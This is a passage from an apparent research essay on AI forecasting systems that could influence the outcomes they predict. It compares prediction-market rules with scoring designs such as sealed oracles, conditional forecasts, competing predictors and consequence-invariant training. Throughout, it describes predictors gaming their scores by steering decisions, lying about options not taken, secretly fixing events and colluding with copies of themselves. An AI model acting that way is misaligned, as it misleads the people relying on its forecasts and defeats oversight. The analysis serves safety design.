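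The extra filter would take little compute. FutureWorld filters each question using its wording and an optional short description, without searching the web, so adding a fourth filter would increase the compute used for filtering by roughly a third. But with so little information, the filter would identify a council vote without detecting that the council is evenly split. It might also miss an obscure statistic that one official compiles.

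Suppose one question in 20 is easy to influence, so a pool of 2,000 contains 100 of them. A random selection of 500 would include about 25. If a filter removes 90% of the easy ones and wrongly removes 10% of the rest, 1,720 questions remain, of which 10 are easy to influence. A random selection of 500 from those would include about three.

If all three questions were toss-ups and the model made each outcome certain, its average Brier score would improve by 0.0015, compared with 0.0125 for 25 such questions. The 0.0015 improvement is much smaller than the 0.0213 that Turtel and colleagues' model gained from training, but larger than the 0.0005 gap between their two versions. Screening would therefore remove most of what a model could gain by influencing outcomes, but it would not ensure that the better forecaster wins a close ranking.

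The developer can still train on decisions after people have made them. If the filter keeps a council vote out of live training, the developer can use it as a closed question a week later, when no forecast can change it. This loses some of the advantages of live training. Han and colleagues point out that a model can't find the answer to an event that hasn't happened, whereas replaying past questions needs an archive of dated pages with nothing from after the forecast date. But for training, screening loses little and handles the problem with decisions fairly well.

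Applying the same filter to users' questions would be a mistake. Someone deciding whether to open a shop beside the library wants to know whether the library will close, and a refusal would send them to another model whose developer may do no screening. The CFTC has a similar worry about foreign exchanges. A developer can instead let the model answer but leave the forecast out of the model's scores. The model then gains no points if the forecast comes true, though publishing it may still affect the vote.

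### More than one reading

Exchanges can make settlement harder to manipulate by using clear criteria and a source that no single person controls. In the June proposal, the CFTC gave weight to objective, publicly verifiable data, partly because they leave less room for biased judgement, but it left the choice of source to the exchanges. Averaging readings over a minute nearly eliminated the profits from manipulating Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts. Moving the Paris temperature contract to another airport still left it dependent on one station.

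Combining readings from several stations would help, and a median would resist tampering better than an average. Suppose five stations around Paris record highs of 18.4, 18.6, 18.8, 18.9 and 19.1°C, and someone heats the middle one to 21.9°C. The average rises from 18.76 to 19.38°C, so a contract that rounds down would settle at 19°C instead of 18°C. The median (the middle value) rises only from 18.8 to 18.9°C, so the contract would still settle at 18°C. To push the median much higher, a bettor would have to heat at least three of the five stations.

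The counterpart is an answer key in which each label depends on more than one reading. FutureWorld doesn't work this way yet. Han and colleagues store each question's source website and address, and a program written for that source looks up the result.

FutureWorld discards over a third of its questions for lack of a result, and requiring a second source would make it discard more. If an independent source could confirm 80% of the roughly 320 questions left each day, about 256 would remain. The developer could make up the difference by starting with more questions. Finding independent sources is harder, because news sites that repeat the same press release count as only one source.

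Requiring sources to agree is probably worthwhile even if no model ever tampers with one, because it removes some of the ordinary mistakes in an answer key that would otherwise train a forecaster on wrong answers. It would matter more for an agent that can edit public pages, since that agent could otherwise change the page that settles its own question.

Averaging over time changes the question, though. A farmer worried about frost tonight needs tonight's low, not the week's average, and longer averages also delay the reward. Combining readings from several nearby stations avoids both problems.

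This safeguard is a poor fit for decisions. A council vote has one official count, and checking it against the local newspaper guards only against a false record. If an agent persuades the undecided councillor, the result is genuine and every source will report it correctly.

### Knowing who the traders are

Kalshi's ban on traders who have any influence over an outcome works only if Kalshi knows who its traders are and where they work. Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* reports that Kalshi recently began checking employment in selected markets where confidential information is especially valuable.

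Until now, US exchanges have had to give the CFTC data identifying a trader only if they already held it. This mattered less when most people traded through brokers, who had their own reporting duties, but many people now trade event contracts directly. In June the CFTC proposed that exchanges collect the legal name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer of every customer who trades standard event contracts. It approved a final reporting rule on 23 November (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The rule applies from 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect identity data (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

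An exchange that knows where its customers work can check whether a shipping clerk is betting on the company that employs them. Breen adds that the CFTC wants identity data to help it monitor exchanges that list similar contracts.

Such data is less useful when a bettor's influence doesn't come from their own job. Someone can hold a lighter under a thermometer without working for a weather service, and a clerk can ask a cousin to place the bet. The rule also covers only exchanges that the CFTC regulates, which leaves out Polymarket's main exchange.

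### Separating the forecaster from the agents

A league can forbid its players to bet. The counterpart for an AI predictor is to withhold tools that could change the events it forecasts. FutureWorld does this, because its model can only search and forecast.

For a forecaster in public use, the developer would need to do several things:

- Give the forecaster tools that can read pages but can't send messages, edit files or spend money.
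- Avoid rewarding any agent that acts in the world for the accuracy of forecasts about what it does.
- Keep parameters trained on live outcomes out of models that act.
- Record which accounts, projects and customers its agents work with, and check forecasting questions against the record.

The record serves the same purpose as the employer field on a trader's form. Suppose a developer's coding agent is working on a small software project when someone asks the developer's forecaster whether the project's next version will be out by Friday. The developer could see the overlap in the record and leave that forecast unscored.

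Read-only tools are easy to provide, but a forecaster that can't write to an expert has to rely on what the expert has published. Markets also lose information when they exclude informed traders. In its June proposal, the CFTC noted that a price carries little information when the only people with real insight are barred from trading, as with contracts on the location of a military attack. An AI developer can partly avoid this loss by letting the forecaster read a coding agent's progress notes while giving the agent no share of the forecaster's score.

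Keeping a forecaster's parameters separate from an agent's is harder. A player banned from betting is one person, but a company can run the same model as a forecaster and an agent at the same time. Developers also have good reasons to want one general-purpose model that is good at both, and maintaining a separate forecaster costs money. The separation matters less if the model learned to forecast only from closed questions, because that training never rewarded influencing outcomes. A model trained on open questions and then given an email account is a bigger risk, even if it couldn't send email during training.

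Separation also has no effect on people or agents who read a published forecast. If a coding agent reads that a release has a 20% chance of arriving by Friday, it may work on another task first and so cause the delay. This can happen even if the forecaster has no tools. A developer's record also can't cover customers who connect the forecaster to their own agents, or anyone who downloads an open model and gives it new tools.

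A strict separation between forecasting an outcome and influencing it would also get in the way of ordinary help. Someone applying for planning permission might ask an assistant how likely approval is, and then reasonably ask it to improve the application to raise that chance. An assistant that could do only one of these would be less useful.

An assistant that acts to influence an outcome should not also be scored on predicting it. It can estimate the chance that a user's application will be approved and also rewrite the application, as long as its developer doesn't reward it for an accurate estimate. With that reward, the assistant could gain from making the application hopeless as well as from making it excellent, since either would make the result easier to predict. The drawback of leaving the estimate unscored is that the developer learns less about how well the assistant forecasts its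 own users' affairs, which may be where users rely on it most.

### What a limit on stakes would limit

Traders on US exchanges currently pay up front the most they could lose on an event contract. PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide* (2026) notes that in March the CFTC asked whether exchanges should be able to offer margin, which would let traders put down only part of that sum. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* reports that the CFTC has also asked whether its new reporting system should later cover contracts that traders haven't fully paid for.

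Requiring bettors to pay in full limits stakes, though only weakly. Influencing the event was worth $4,000 to the bettor who spent $2,000 on contracts at 20 cents. If the exchange had required a deposit of only a tenth of the price, the same $2,000 would have controlled ten times as many contracts, and the same influence would have been worth $40,000.

An exchange that wants a tighter limit would do better to cap contracts than dollars. A $500 cap would allow only 2,500 contracts at 20 cents, but about 90,000 at the price in the Paris case. A cap of 2,500 contracts would have limited the Paris bettor's payout to $2,500. A bettor can get around either cap by opening several accounts, so both caps depend on the exchange knowing who owns each account.

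Operators of AI agents that trade can apply a cap on contracts directly. For a predictor that earns points, the obvious counterpart is a cap on the reward for each question, but the Brier score already has a maximum. A tighter cap would only slightly reduce the gain from manipulation, and it would distort forecasts. Suppose a developer gave no extra credit for any penalty below 0.04, the penalty for a correct forecast of 80%. A predictor that turned a toss-up into a certainty would still gain 0.21 instead of 0.25. A model that believed an event had a 90% chance would do best to report 80%, because a higher number could lose points but never gain any. Other changes to the score may work better.

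A limit on the number of scored questions that depend on one event would be more useful. FutureWorld generates questions from templates, so it could produce ten about different temperature bands in Dallas on the same day, all settled by one reading. It already thins out near-duplicates, and a developer could tighten this into a firm rule of one scored question per event. The developer would lose little when there are about four times as many candidate questions as places. The rule would miss less obvious links, such as questions about a tariff and a treaty that both depend on the same election.

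It would also help to limit how many people rely on one model. Suppose a forecast that everyone reads moves a toss-up by 10 percentage points. If only a tenth of the audience reads it and the effect shrinks in proportion, the event moves by 1 point. The improvement in the expected Brier score then falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. For an event that starts at 80% and is pushed upward, it falls about elevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.0061. Shrinking the audience therefore reduces the reward at least proportionally.

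The developer is the wrong party to impose this limit because it presumably wants more users. A hospital or newspaper has more reason to consult several forecasters, and it may lose little accuracy by doing so when the leading models have nearly the same scores. The forecasters would have to run on different models.

This limit works better than refusing to answer when forecasts are about decisions. A council could read three independent forecasts about the effects of closing a library, and no single predictor would have much influence over the vote. The limit works less well for a dramatic forecast, such as one of a bank run, because other outlets would repeat it within minutes to people who don't use the model.

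### Verdicts

| Betting rule | Counterpart for an AI predictor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| List only contracts that are hard to manipulate | Screen the questions used for live training and ranking | Works: it is cheap, and decisions can return as closed questions |
| The same | Refuse users' questions about events that are easy to influence | Fails: it removes many of the forecasts people most want |
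| Settle on averages or several sources | Require independent sources to agree on each label | Works in part: it protects measurements but not decisions |
| Ban players and insiders | Keep live outcome scores away from models and tools that act on the same events | Works in part: one model often does both jobs, and readers can still react to forecasts |
| Collect traders' identities and employers | Record where each model's agents work, and check questions against the record | Works in part: it misses customers' own agents and downloaded models |
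| Limit stakes | Cap the reward on each question | Fails: the Brier score already has a maximum, and a tighter cap discourages honest forecasts |
| The same | Score only one question per event | Works: it costs little, though it misses hidden links between events |
| The same | Limit how many people rely on one model | Works in part: it needs several different forecasters, and news of a dramatic forecast spreads anyway |

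## Can forecasts be scored so that influence earns nothing?

A regulator can ban a contract or fine a trader, but while the contract exists, a winning "yes" pays $1 even if the bettor caused the event. The developer of an AI predictor also sets the scoring rule, and can try to design one that doesn't reward the predictor for influencing the event. Researchers have proposed four main designs: scoring only forecasts that nobody reads, asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision, scoring predictors against one another, and keeping the consequences of published forecasts out of training.

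### Scoring only what nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can do nothing but answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about one: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from its confinement. Their "counterfactual oracle" handles each question as follows:

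1. The oracle forecasts something that an automated system can later measure.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to seal the forecast.
3. If the draw seals it, no person sees it. The automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the forecast.

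In symbols, the reward is I × S, where I is 1 for a sealed forecast and 0 otherwise, and S is the proper score. A manipulative answer works only if someone reads it, and then the reward is zero whatever happens. A sealed forecast can't affect the event, so the best report is the event's probability given that nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram of two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world where the answer goes unread, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people read it.

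This works well in the hospital that gives extra care above a 70% forecast. Suppose the hospital gives only ordinary care when it has no forecast, so that 90% of these patients die. The oracle then forecasts 90%. When the hospital sees this forecast, it gives the extra care and only 20% die, so the forecast turns out badly wrong because it led the hospital to save patients. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them prevent the predicted harm.

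Other readers want to know what will happen after they have read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When investors did see it, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on published ones. A company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. The only published forecast that would come true for that company is 10.5, and publishing it would raise the profit from 6 to 10.5. To be accurate in public, the network would have to account for its own effect on profits, which the design avoids rewarding.

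The draw that decides whether a forecast is scored must come after the forecast is made. If the oracle had access to the result beforehand, it would have no incentive to be accurate when its answer would go unscored. The outcome must also become known when the forecast is sealed. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone will try the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast.

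Sealing a forecast works only if no other forecast on the same question is released. If the developer seals one oracle's answer and then asks another oracle the same question, the first can anticipate this and will forecast a world in which people read the second's answer. A company that runs many copies of a model constantly has this problem. It might seal a training copy's forecast that petrol will run short while public copies tell a million people the same thing. If drivers then empty the pumps, the sealed forecast scores well. To prevent this, the developer would have to score forecasts only on questions that its public copies don't answer.

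Influence can also carry over from one question to another. A forecast of trouble at a bank, published on Monday, could make Tuesday's sealed questions about the bank easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke prevent this by ending the oracle's episode before anyone reads its answer, so Tuesday's score is not part of its reward. But a developer who keeps the model with the best average score on sealed questions over a month brings back the incentive to influence outcomes.

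Sealing a forecast also doesn't stop the predictor from acting to make it come true. An agent that predicts a software project will be released by Friday, then fixes two bugs so that it is, gains as much from a sealed forecast as from a published one.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the system computes its answer using a model of a world where nobody will read it, while its real users see every answer. This avoids withholding forecasts, but the forecasts then depend on how good that model is.

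Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of harmless answers, but this doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. In the hospital example, a single number between 0% and 100% is enough to lead staff to withhold care.

### A forecast for each option

A developer can ask for a forecast under each decision readers might make, instead of hiding the forecast from them. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, no single published probability of a large outbreak can be right, but separate probabilities for each decision can be, at 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The officials impose distancing, and the forecast for that option comes true. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it forecasts temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

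Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. If nurses relax after reading that patients usually survive with extra care, the forecast also affects patients through the nurses' behavior, and there may again be no correct forecast.

These conditional forecasts help a council that wants to know what closing a library would do, but not a shopkeeper who wants to know whether the council will close it, because the shopkeeper needs a forecast of the decision itself.

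They also let the forecaster steer the decision, as in the hospital that compares two forecasts. Othman and Sandholm showed this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) with an example that Hudson uses, as do Boeken and colleagues. A decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of a good outcome. Option 1 leads to a good outcome half the time and option 2 a quarter of the time. Here a higher log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) is better, and a lower Brier score is better.

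| Report for option 1 | Report for option 2 | Option taken | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | 1 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | 2 | −0.56 | 0.19 |

The lie halves the chance of a good outcome and improves the predictor's score. Because nobody takes option 1, people don't find out that the 20% forecast was false.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can remove a single forecaster's reward for influence if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the developer doesn't have to specify which are desirable.

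In their example, the forecaster lies only about the option not taken. Boeken and colleagues prove that if there are no limits on how decision-makers react to forecasts, ordinary proper scoring rules can also reward lying about the option taken. Suppose the event has a 50% chance under option 1 and a 95% chance under option 2, but the decision-maker takes option 2 only if the forecast for it is exactly 90%. An honest forecaster ends up with option 1 and an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one who says 90% gets option 2 and a better expected score of 0.05. Few people react this way to one exact number, though the hospital's 70% threshold comes close.

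### Three repairs

Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by choosing at random, with a known, nonzero probability for every option, and dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen. The expected score is then the sum of the forecaster's ordinary scores on all the options, so the forecaster can't gain by steering the choice. With Brier scores, where lower is better, honest reports in Othman and Sandholm's example total 0.4375, and the lie about option 1 raises the total to 0.5275.

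The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose a bad option, so the hospital would have to withhold extra care from some patients to keep its forecaster honest. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a decision-maker can come close to always choosing the best option by giving it a high probability. But if the hospital withheld care only 1% of the time, each of those cases would count a hundred times over in the forecaster's score, and Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

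Another fix is to drop symmetry and give the forecaster a score equal to the decision-maker's gain. If a good outcome is worth 1, the honest forecaster expects 0.5 and the liar 0.25. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that it can never outweigh the benefit of choosing the better option. This requires the developer to state what the decision-maker values and to know roughly how much the options differ in value. The predictor also ends up with something like a "yes" contract on the good outcome, so one that could alter the hospital's records would gain by recording deaths as recoveries.

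The last repair removes the part of the score that influence improves. The expected Brier score is (p − r)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true chance and r the report. Boeken and colleagues keep the first term and drop the second, which measures how unpredictable the event is. An honest forecast then scores zero, the best possible, whether the event is a toss-up or a certainty, so a predictor gains nothing by raising an event's chance from 50% to 95% and reporting 95%.

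Since nobody knows p, the developer has to estimate the gap from repeated cases. Suppose a predictor gives ten similar patients a 70% risk of death and eight die. The observed rate is 80%, so the raw gap is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Luck also affects a rate based on only ten cases, so the formula subtracts 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 9, or about 0.018, to correct for it. The result is about −0.008. Single estimates can be negative, but they are right on average.

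This method needs at least two cases for each option, and the cases must have the same chance. But a vote on a library happens only once. Pooling unlike events would penalize a forecaster for telling them apart. If one event has a 90% chance and another has a 10% chance, a report of 50% for both matches their average exactly.

The predictor also still has some incentive to interfere when it is unsure of p. Suppose it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, and reports 50%. Its expected gap is 0.04, and making the event certain would reduce that to zero. This gain is much smaller than the 0.25 it would get from the same interference under a plain Brier score. The repair also doesn't penalize steering. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the honest forecaster and the liar both score zero.

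### Predictors that compete

Hudson's design keeps a symmetric score but uses more than one predictor. Each predictor's score is the average Brier penalty of its rivals minus its own penalty, so the scores always add up to zero. With two predictors that report a and b for the option taken, where the true chance is q,

expected score of the first predictor = (b − q)² − (a − q)²

The term q(1 − q) cancels because both predictors face the same event. Making the event more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains on the other.

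The decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then takes the best option. Hudson's theorem is that if every predictor knows the true chances, the decision-maker always chooses the option it would have chosen with full knowledge. Hudson proves this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing its own.

Suppose both predictors in the two-option example report 20% for option 1. The decision-maker takes option 2, and both score zero. If either predictor instead reports the true 50%, the decision-maker believes the higher figure and takes option 1, and the honest predictor earns 0.09 at its rival's expense. Overstating also fails. If one predictor reports 60% for option 2, the decision-maker takes it, and a rival that reported the true 25% earns 0.1225. Whenever a lie changes the decision, some rival can earn a positive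 score by telling the truth. Hudson shows that every predictor expects exactly zero in equilibrium, so no equilibrium can include such a lie.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score can do this, so developers can't expect this kind of honesty by default and would have to build the competition deliberately.

The options have to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so a predictor could still steer the diner to a cheap dish by forecasting a disappointing meal. Listing every dish at every restaurant makes the list long, but the decision-maker can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half is better, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 options. Decision-makers can also randomise a little to get honest forecasts for options they usually don't choose. Unlike Chen and Kash's method, this never requires taking a terrible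 option.

Hudson tested two forms of competition in the simulations where a lone model had learned to steer a choice among eight actions. The simulations had eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself. Because their forecasts were identical, the two tied on every action, so the model gained nothing by steering the choice. It could still learn, because a more accurate forecast would beat the frozen copy. In the other version, Hudson switched off random parts of the model's network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which then competed.

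Neither competing version learned to steer. When Hudson started with a model that already steered, competing against an identical copy worked about as well as training on past data alone, and only the version with two different forecasts did better. The results did not change much when Hudson used a Brier score, added more predictors or pretrained on past data.

### Why zero-sum markets don't stop fixers

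Prediction markets are also zero-sum before fees, yet people who fix events make money in them, as the likely manipulators of Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts did. Hudson's theorem assumes every predictor knows the true chances, but a fixer profits by knowing something the others don't.

Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and two predictors are each scored on how much their Brier score beats the other's. If one secretly raises the chance to 95% and reports 95% while the other still reports 20%, the first earns 0.5625 on average, the same as it would against a market price of 20%. Competition removes the gain from influence that rivals can foresee, such as a hospital's reaction to a forecast, but in this example it makes secret influence five times as valuable as it would be under a plain Brier score.

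Suspicion only halves the fixer's gain. Suppose the second predictor learns that its rival fixes half of these events, but not which ones. Its best forecast for each event is 57.5%, halfway between 20% and 95%. The fixer knows which events it fixed, so it earns 0.14 on every event, fixed or not. Over one fixed event and one unfixed event, it makes 0.28, instead of the 0.56 it would make if the second predictor suspected nothing.

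The gain disappears if the rival knows exactly what the fixer did. A developer could arrange this by giving every competing predictor a log of the others' messages and file changes before it forecasts. A betting exchange can't do this, because it can't see a trader's private conduct. The logs can leave out the predictors' searches, so each could still benefit from better research. An email to an expert is harder to classify. If the developer shares it, the predictor that thought to ask gets no advantage from the answer. If the developer doesn't share it, a predictor could use such an email to hide an attempt at influence.

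Hudson says future work should loosen the assumption of equal information. In the experiments, predictors with slightly different forecasts stayed honest, but none could act in secret.

### Copies and collusion

A developer would probably use copies of the same model as competitors. Hudson's proof relies on one predictor choosing differently from the others, but copies tend to make the same choices. If both copies falsely report 20% for the better option, both score zero, so neither gains from the lie, but it also goes unexposed.

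A small outside reward could then be enough to favor the shared lie. If the developer also ranks its models by plain Brier score, the lie improves both copies' scores from 0.25 to 0.1875. Ordinary training is less exposed to this problem, because it adjusts one forecast at a time and rewards whichever variation is closer to the truth. The danger is greater with a capable model that works out what its copy will do.

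Copies can also gain together at an outsider's expense. Suppose two copies and a third predictor compete on the event with a 20% chance. If one copy raises the chance to 95% and tells nobody, it earns 0.56 and the other two lose 0.28 each. If it tells the other copy, each copy earns 0.28 and the outsider loses 0.56. Telling the other copy doubles the copies' combined score from 0.28 to 0.56, so a model aiming to raise that total would share the secret.

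Cooperation between predictors can also favour honesty. Hudson's earlier version of the paper considers a decision-maker who averages the forecasts of three or more predictors. If the predictors all lie about the best option, one of them may be unable to correct the average by switching to honesty, but all except one could correct it together and profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, however, that two oracles restricted to short answers could cooperate by each sending half of a harmful message. They advise developers to score each oracle's answer fully before questioning the next.

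### Training that never sees the consequences

Sealing, conditioning and competition all reward a predictor based on outcomes and try to cancel what it could gain through influence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead propose removing the consequences of a predictor's answers from its training. Their Predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are, given a fixed set of evidence. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner would reach by updating an initial belief on all the evidence.

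The evidence separates facts from things people have said. A flat-earth pamphlet is recorded as a claim someone made, not as a fact about the earth. Bengio and colleagues hope the Predictor will then explain people's goals and deceptions instead of imitating them.

The central requirement is that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This applies to the training objective, the parameter update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep. It covers consequences that have occurred and those that developers only predict or want.

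The ban on selection matters because developers usually save several versions of a model and keep the best. The requirement lets them compare the versions on the fixed data but not by the error of their published forecasts. Suppose ten versions forecast equally well, but one happens to exaggerate in a way that leads readers to make its forecasts come true. Choosing the version whose published forecasts had the lowest error would pick that one, even though no training update had rewarded exaggeration. Krueger and colleagues saw this kind of selection effect when they copied their best-scoring learners.

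Later outcomes aren't lost. Developers can add them to a larger dataset as ordinary records and use them in a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically, as consequence-invariance. Roughly, training should behave the same way if someone swapped future events that the starting beliefs treat as equivalent. They illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a rise equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor rewarded by Brier score, where lower is better, would do best to publish 25% or 75%, because its expected score would be 0.1875, compared with 0.25 at 50%.

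A consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts for mirror-image positions. If it forecasts a 60% chance of a rise when the number is at +3, it must forecast 40% at −3. It therefore can't push the number towards +10 from every starting point. It could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Their safety argument has three parts. Serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, including false assurances to a guardrail that uses the Predictor to check each answer for danger before release. Predictors that make such a pattern of errors are rare at any given level of training error. And training has no signal that would steer it towards them. Their main theorem combines the last two parts:

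probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ rarity × enrichment

Rarity is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. Enrichment is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. If one in a million Predictors were dangerous and training made them at most 100 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. Those numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but don't measure them.

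The theorem covers harms that need many coordinated errors. A forecast that slightly exaggerates a likely outcome needs no coordination, so the theorem offers little protection against it. The ban on rewarding consequences addresses that case.

### Objections to the design

One objection is that a very capable system trained to reduce its errors will learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would happen only if training rewarded influence, and theirs doesn't, because the dataset is fixed before training starts. The training could still produce a system with hidden goals by accident. They argue that such a system would be rare, because it would have to keep up a consistent pattern of errors to do serious damage.

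The Predictor in this design does predict the effects of its forecasts, which addresses another objection, that a Predictor which ignores its own effects will publish forecasts that turn out wrong. It learns to answer questions such as "what would happen if we published 60%?", and separate code, which people can inspect, looks for a number that would still be right once published. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, where any of three forecasts would come true if published, the code could follow a written rule to choose the least harmful one, a 10% chance of a run. If no number would come true, the code can publish the one that would be closest to right.

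That choice still influences the depositors, and somebody has to write the rule. But a regulator or newspaper can read a rule and dispute it, whereas a habit learned from scores is hidden in a model's parameters.

A model might also have learned things that its answers don't reveal. To address this, Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor explain its answers in explicit statements and assign a probability to each one. They concede that this is only a partial solution, since some of what a model has learned may not be expressible in words.

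The proposal is also far from the forecasters developers train today. The Predictor doesn't start from an existing language model, and the process for sorting facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues say the formal condition is hard to certify from a model's behaviour. They leave open how several such Predictors would affect one another and whether a larger system that acts on the forecasts would be safe.

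### What it costs in accuracy

Part of the accuracy lost under these designs came from influence on outcomes rather than information about the world. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguish two goals for a model whose predictions change what it predicts. A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model under the conditions it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested under the conditions that model would produce. The optimal model's error is never higher than the stable model's and may be lower.

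In the earlier example of a mildly self-fulfilling forecast, 80% is the stable forecast and is exactly right. The exaggerated 90% is the optimal forecast because its expected Brier score is better by 0.006. A scoring design that doesn't reward influence gives up that improvement, but readers get a forecast closer to the true probability.

Repeatedly retraining a model on new data usually leads to the stable point if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Finding the optimal point generally requires publishing many different forecasts to see how people react. Developers who avoid such experiments therefore lose little of what ordinary retraining would have found.

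Losing live outcomes is more serious, because a model can't look up the answer to an open question. But a developer can still use them without rewarding influence through publication if it trains on open questions whose forecasts it never publishes, as FutureWorld does. At about 320 settled questions a day, collecting the 7,076 that Turtel and colleagues used in training would take 22 days. Sealing one in ten forecasts from a public service of the same size would take 221 days to yield as many. A separate stream of questions that no user has asked is therefore much faster, but it works only if public copies of the model don't answer the same questions and the model being trained can only read.

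The rule proposed by Bengio and colleagues would probably delay a model's learning more than it would limit its training data. At FutureWorld's rate, a developer that retrained every 90 days would have about 29,000 newly settled questions for each run. Between runs, the model could search for recent news but couldn't learn from its recent mistakes. That would hurt most when the world changes quickly, as in the first weeks of an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody knows how accurate their full design would be.

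None of these methods gives a model much practice at forecasting how its own readers will react. Nobody reads its forecasts on sealed questions, and past questions only show how people reacted to other forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately setting up small cases in which a published forecast changes the result, and adding the records to the training data. What a model learns from these cases may not carry over to a bank run.

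Competition between developers could undermine the ban on selecting by live error. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could favour influence, and customers who choose a forecaster for its record on public questions are also selecting by live error. A developer that followed the rule could lose these customers to one whose forecasts came true partly because people believed them. A leaderboard could avoid rewarding this by ranking models only on forecasts that nobody, including the developer through its other products, published before the event.
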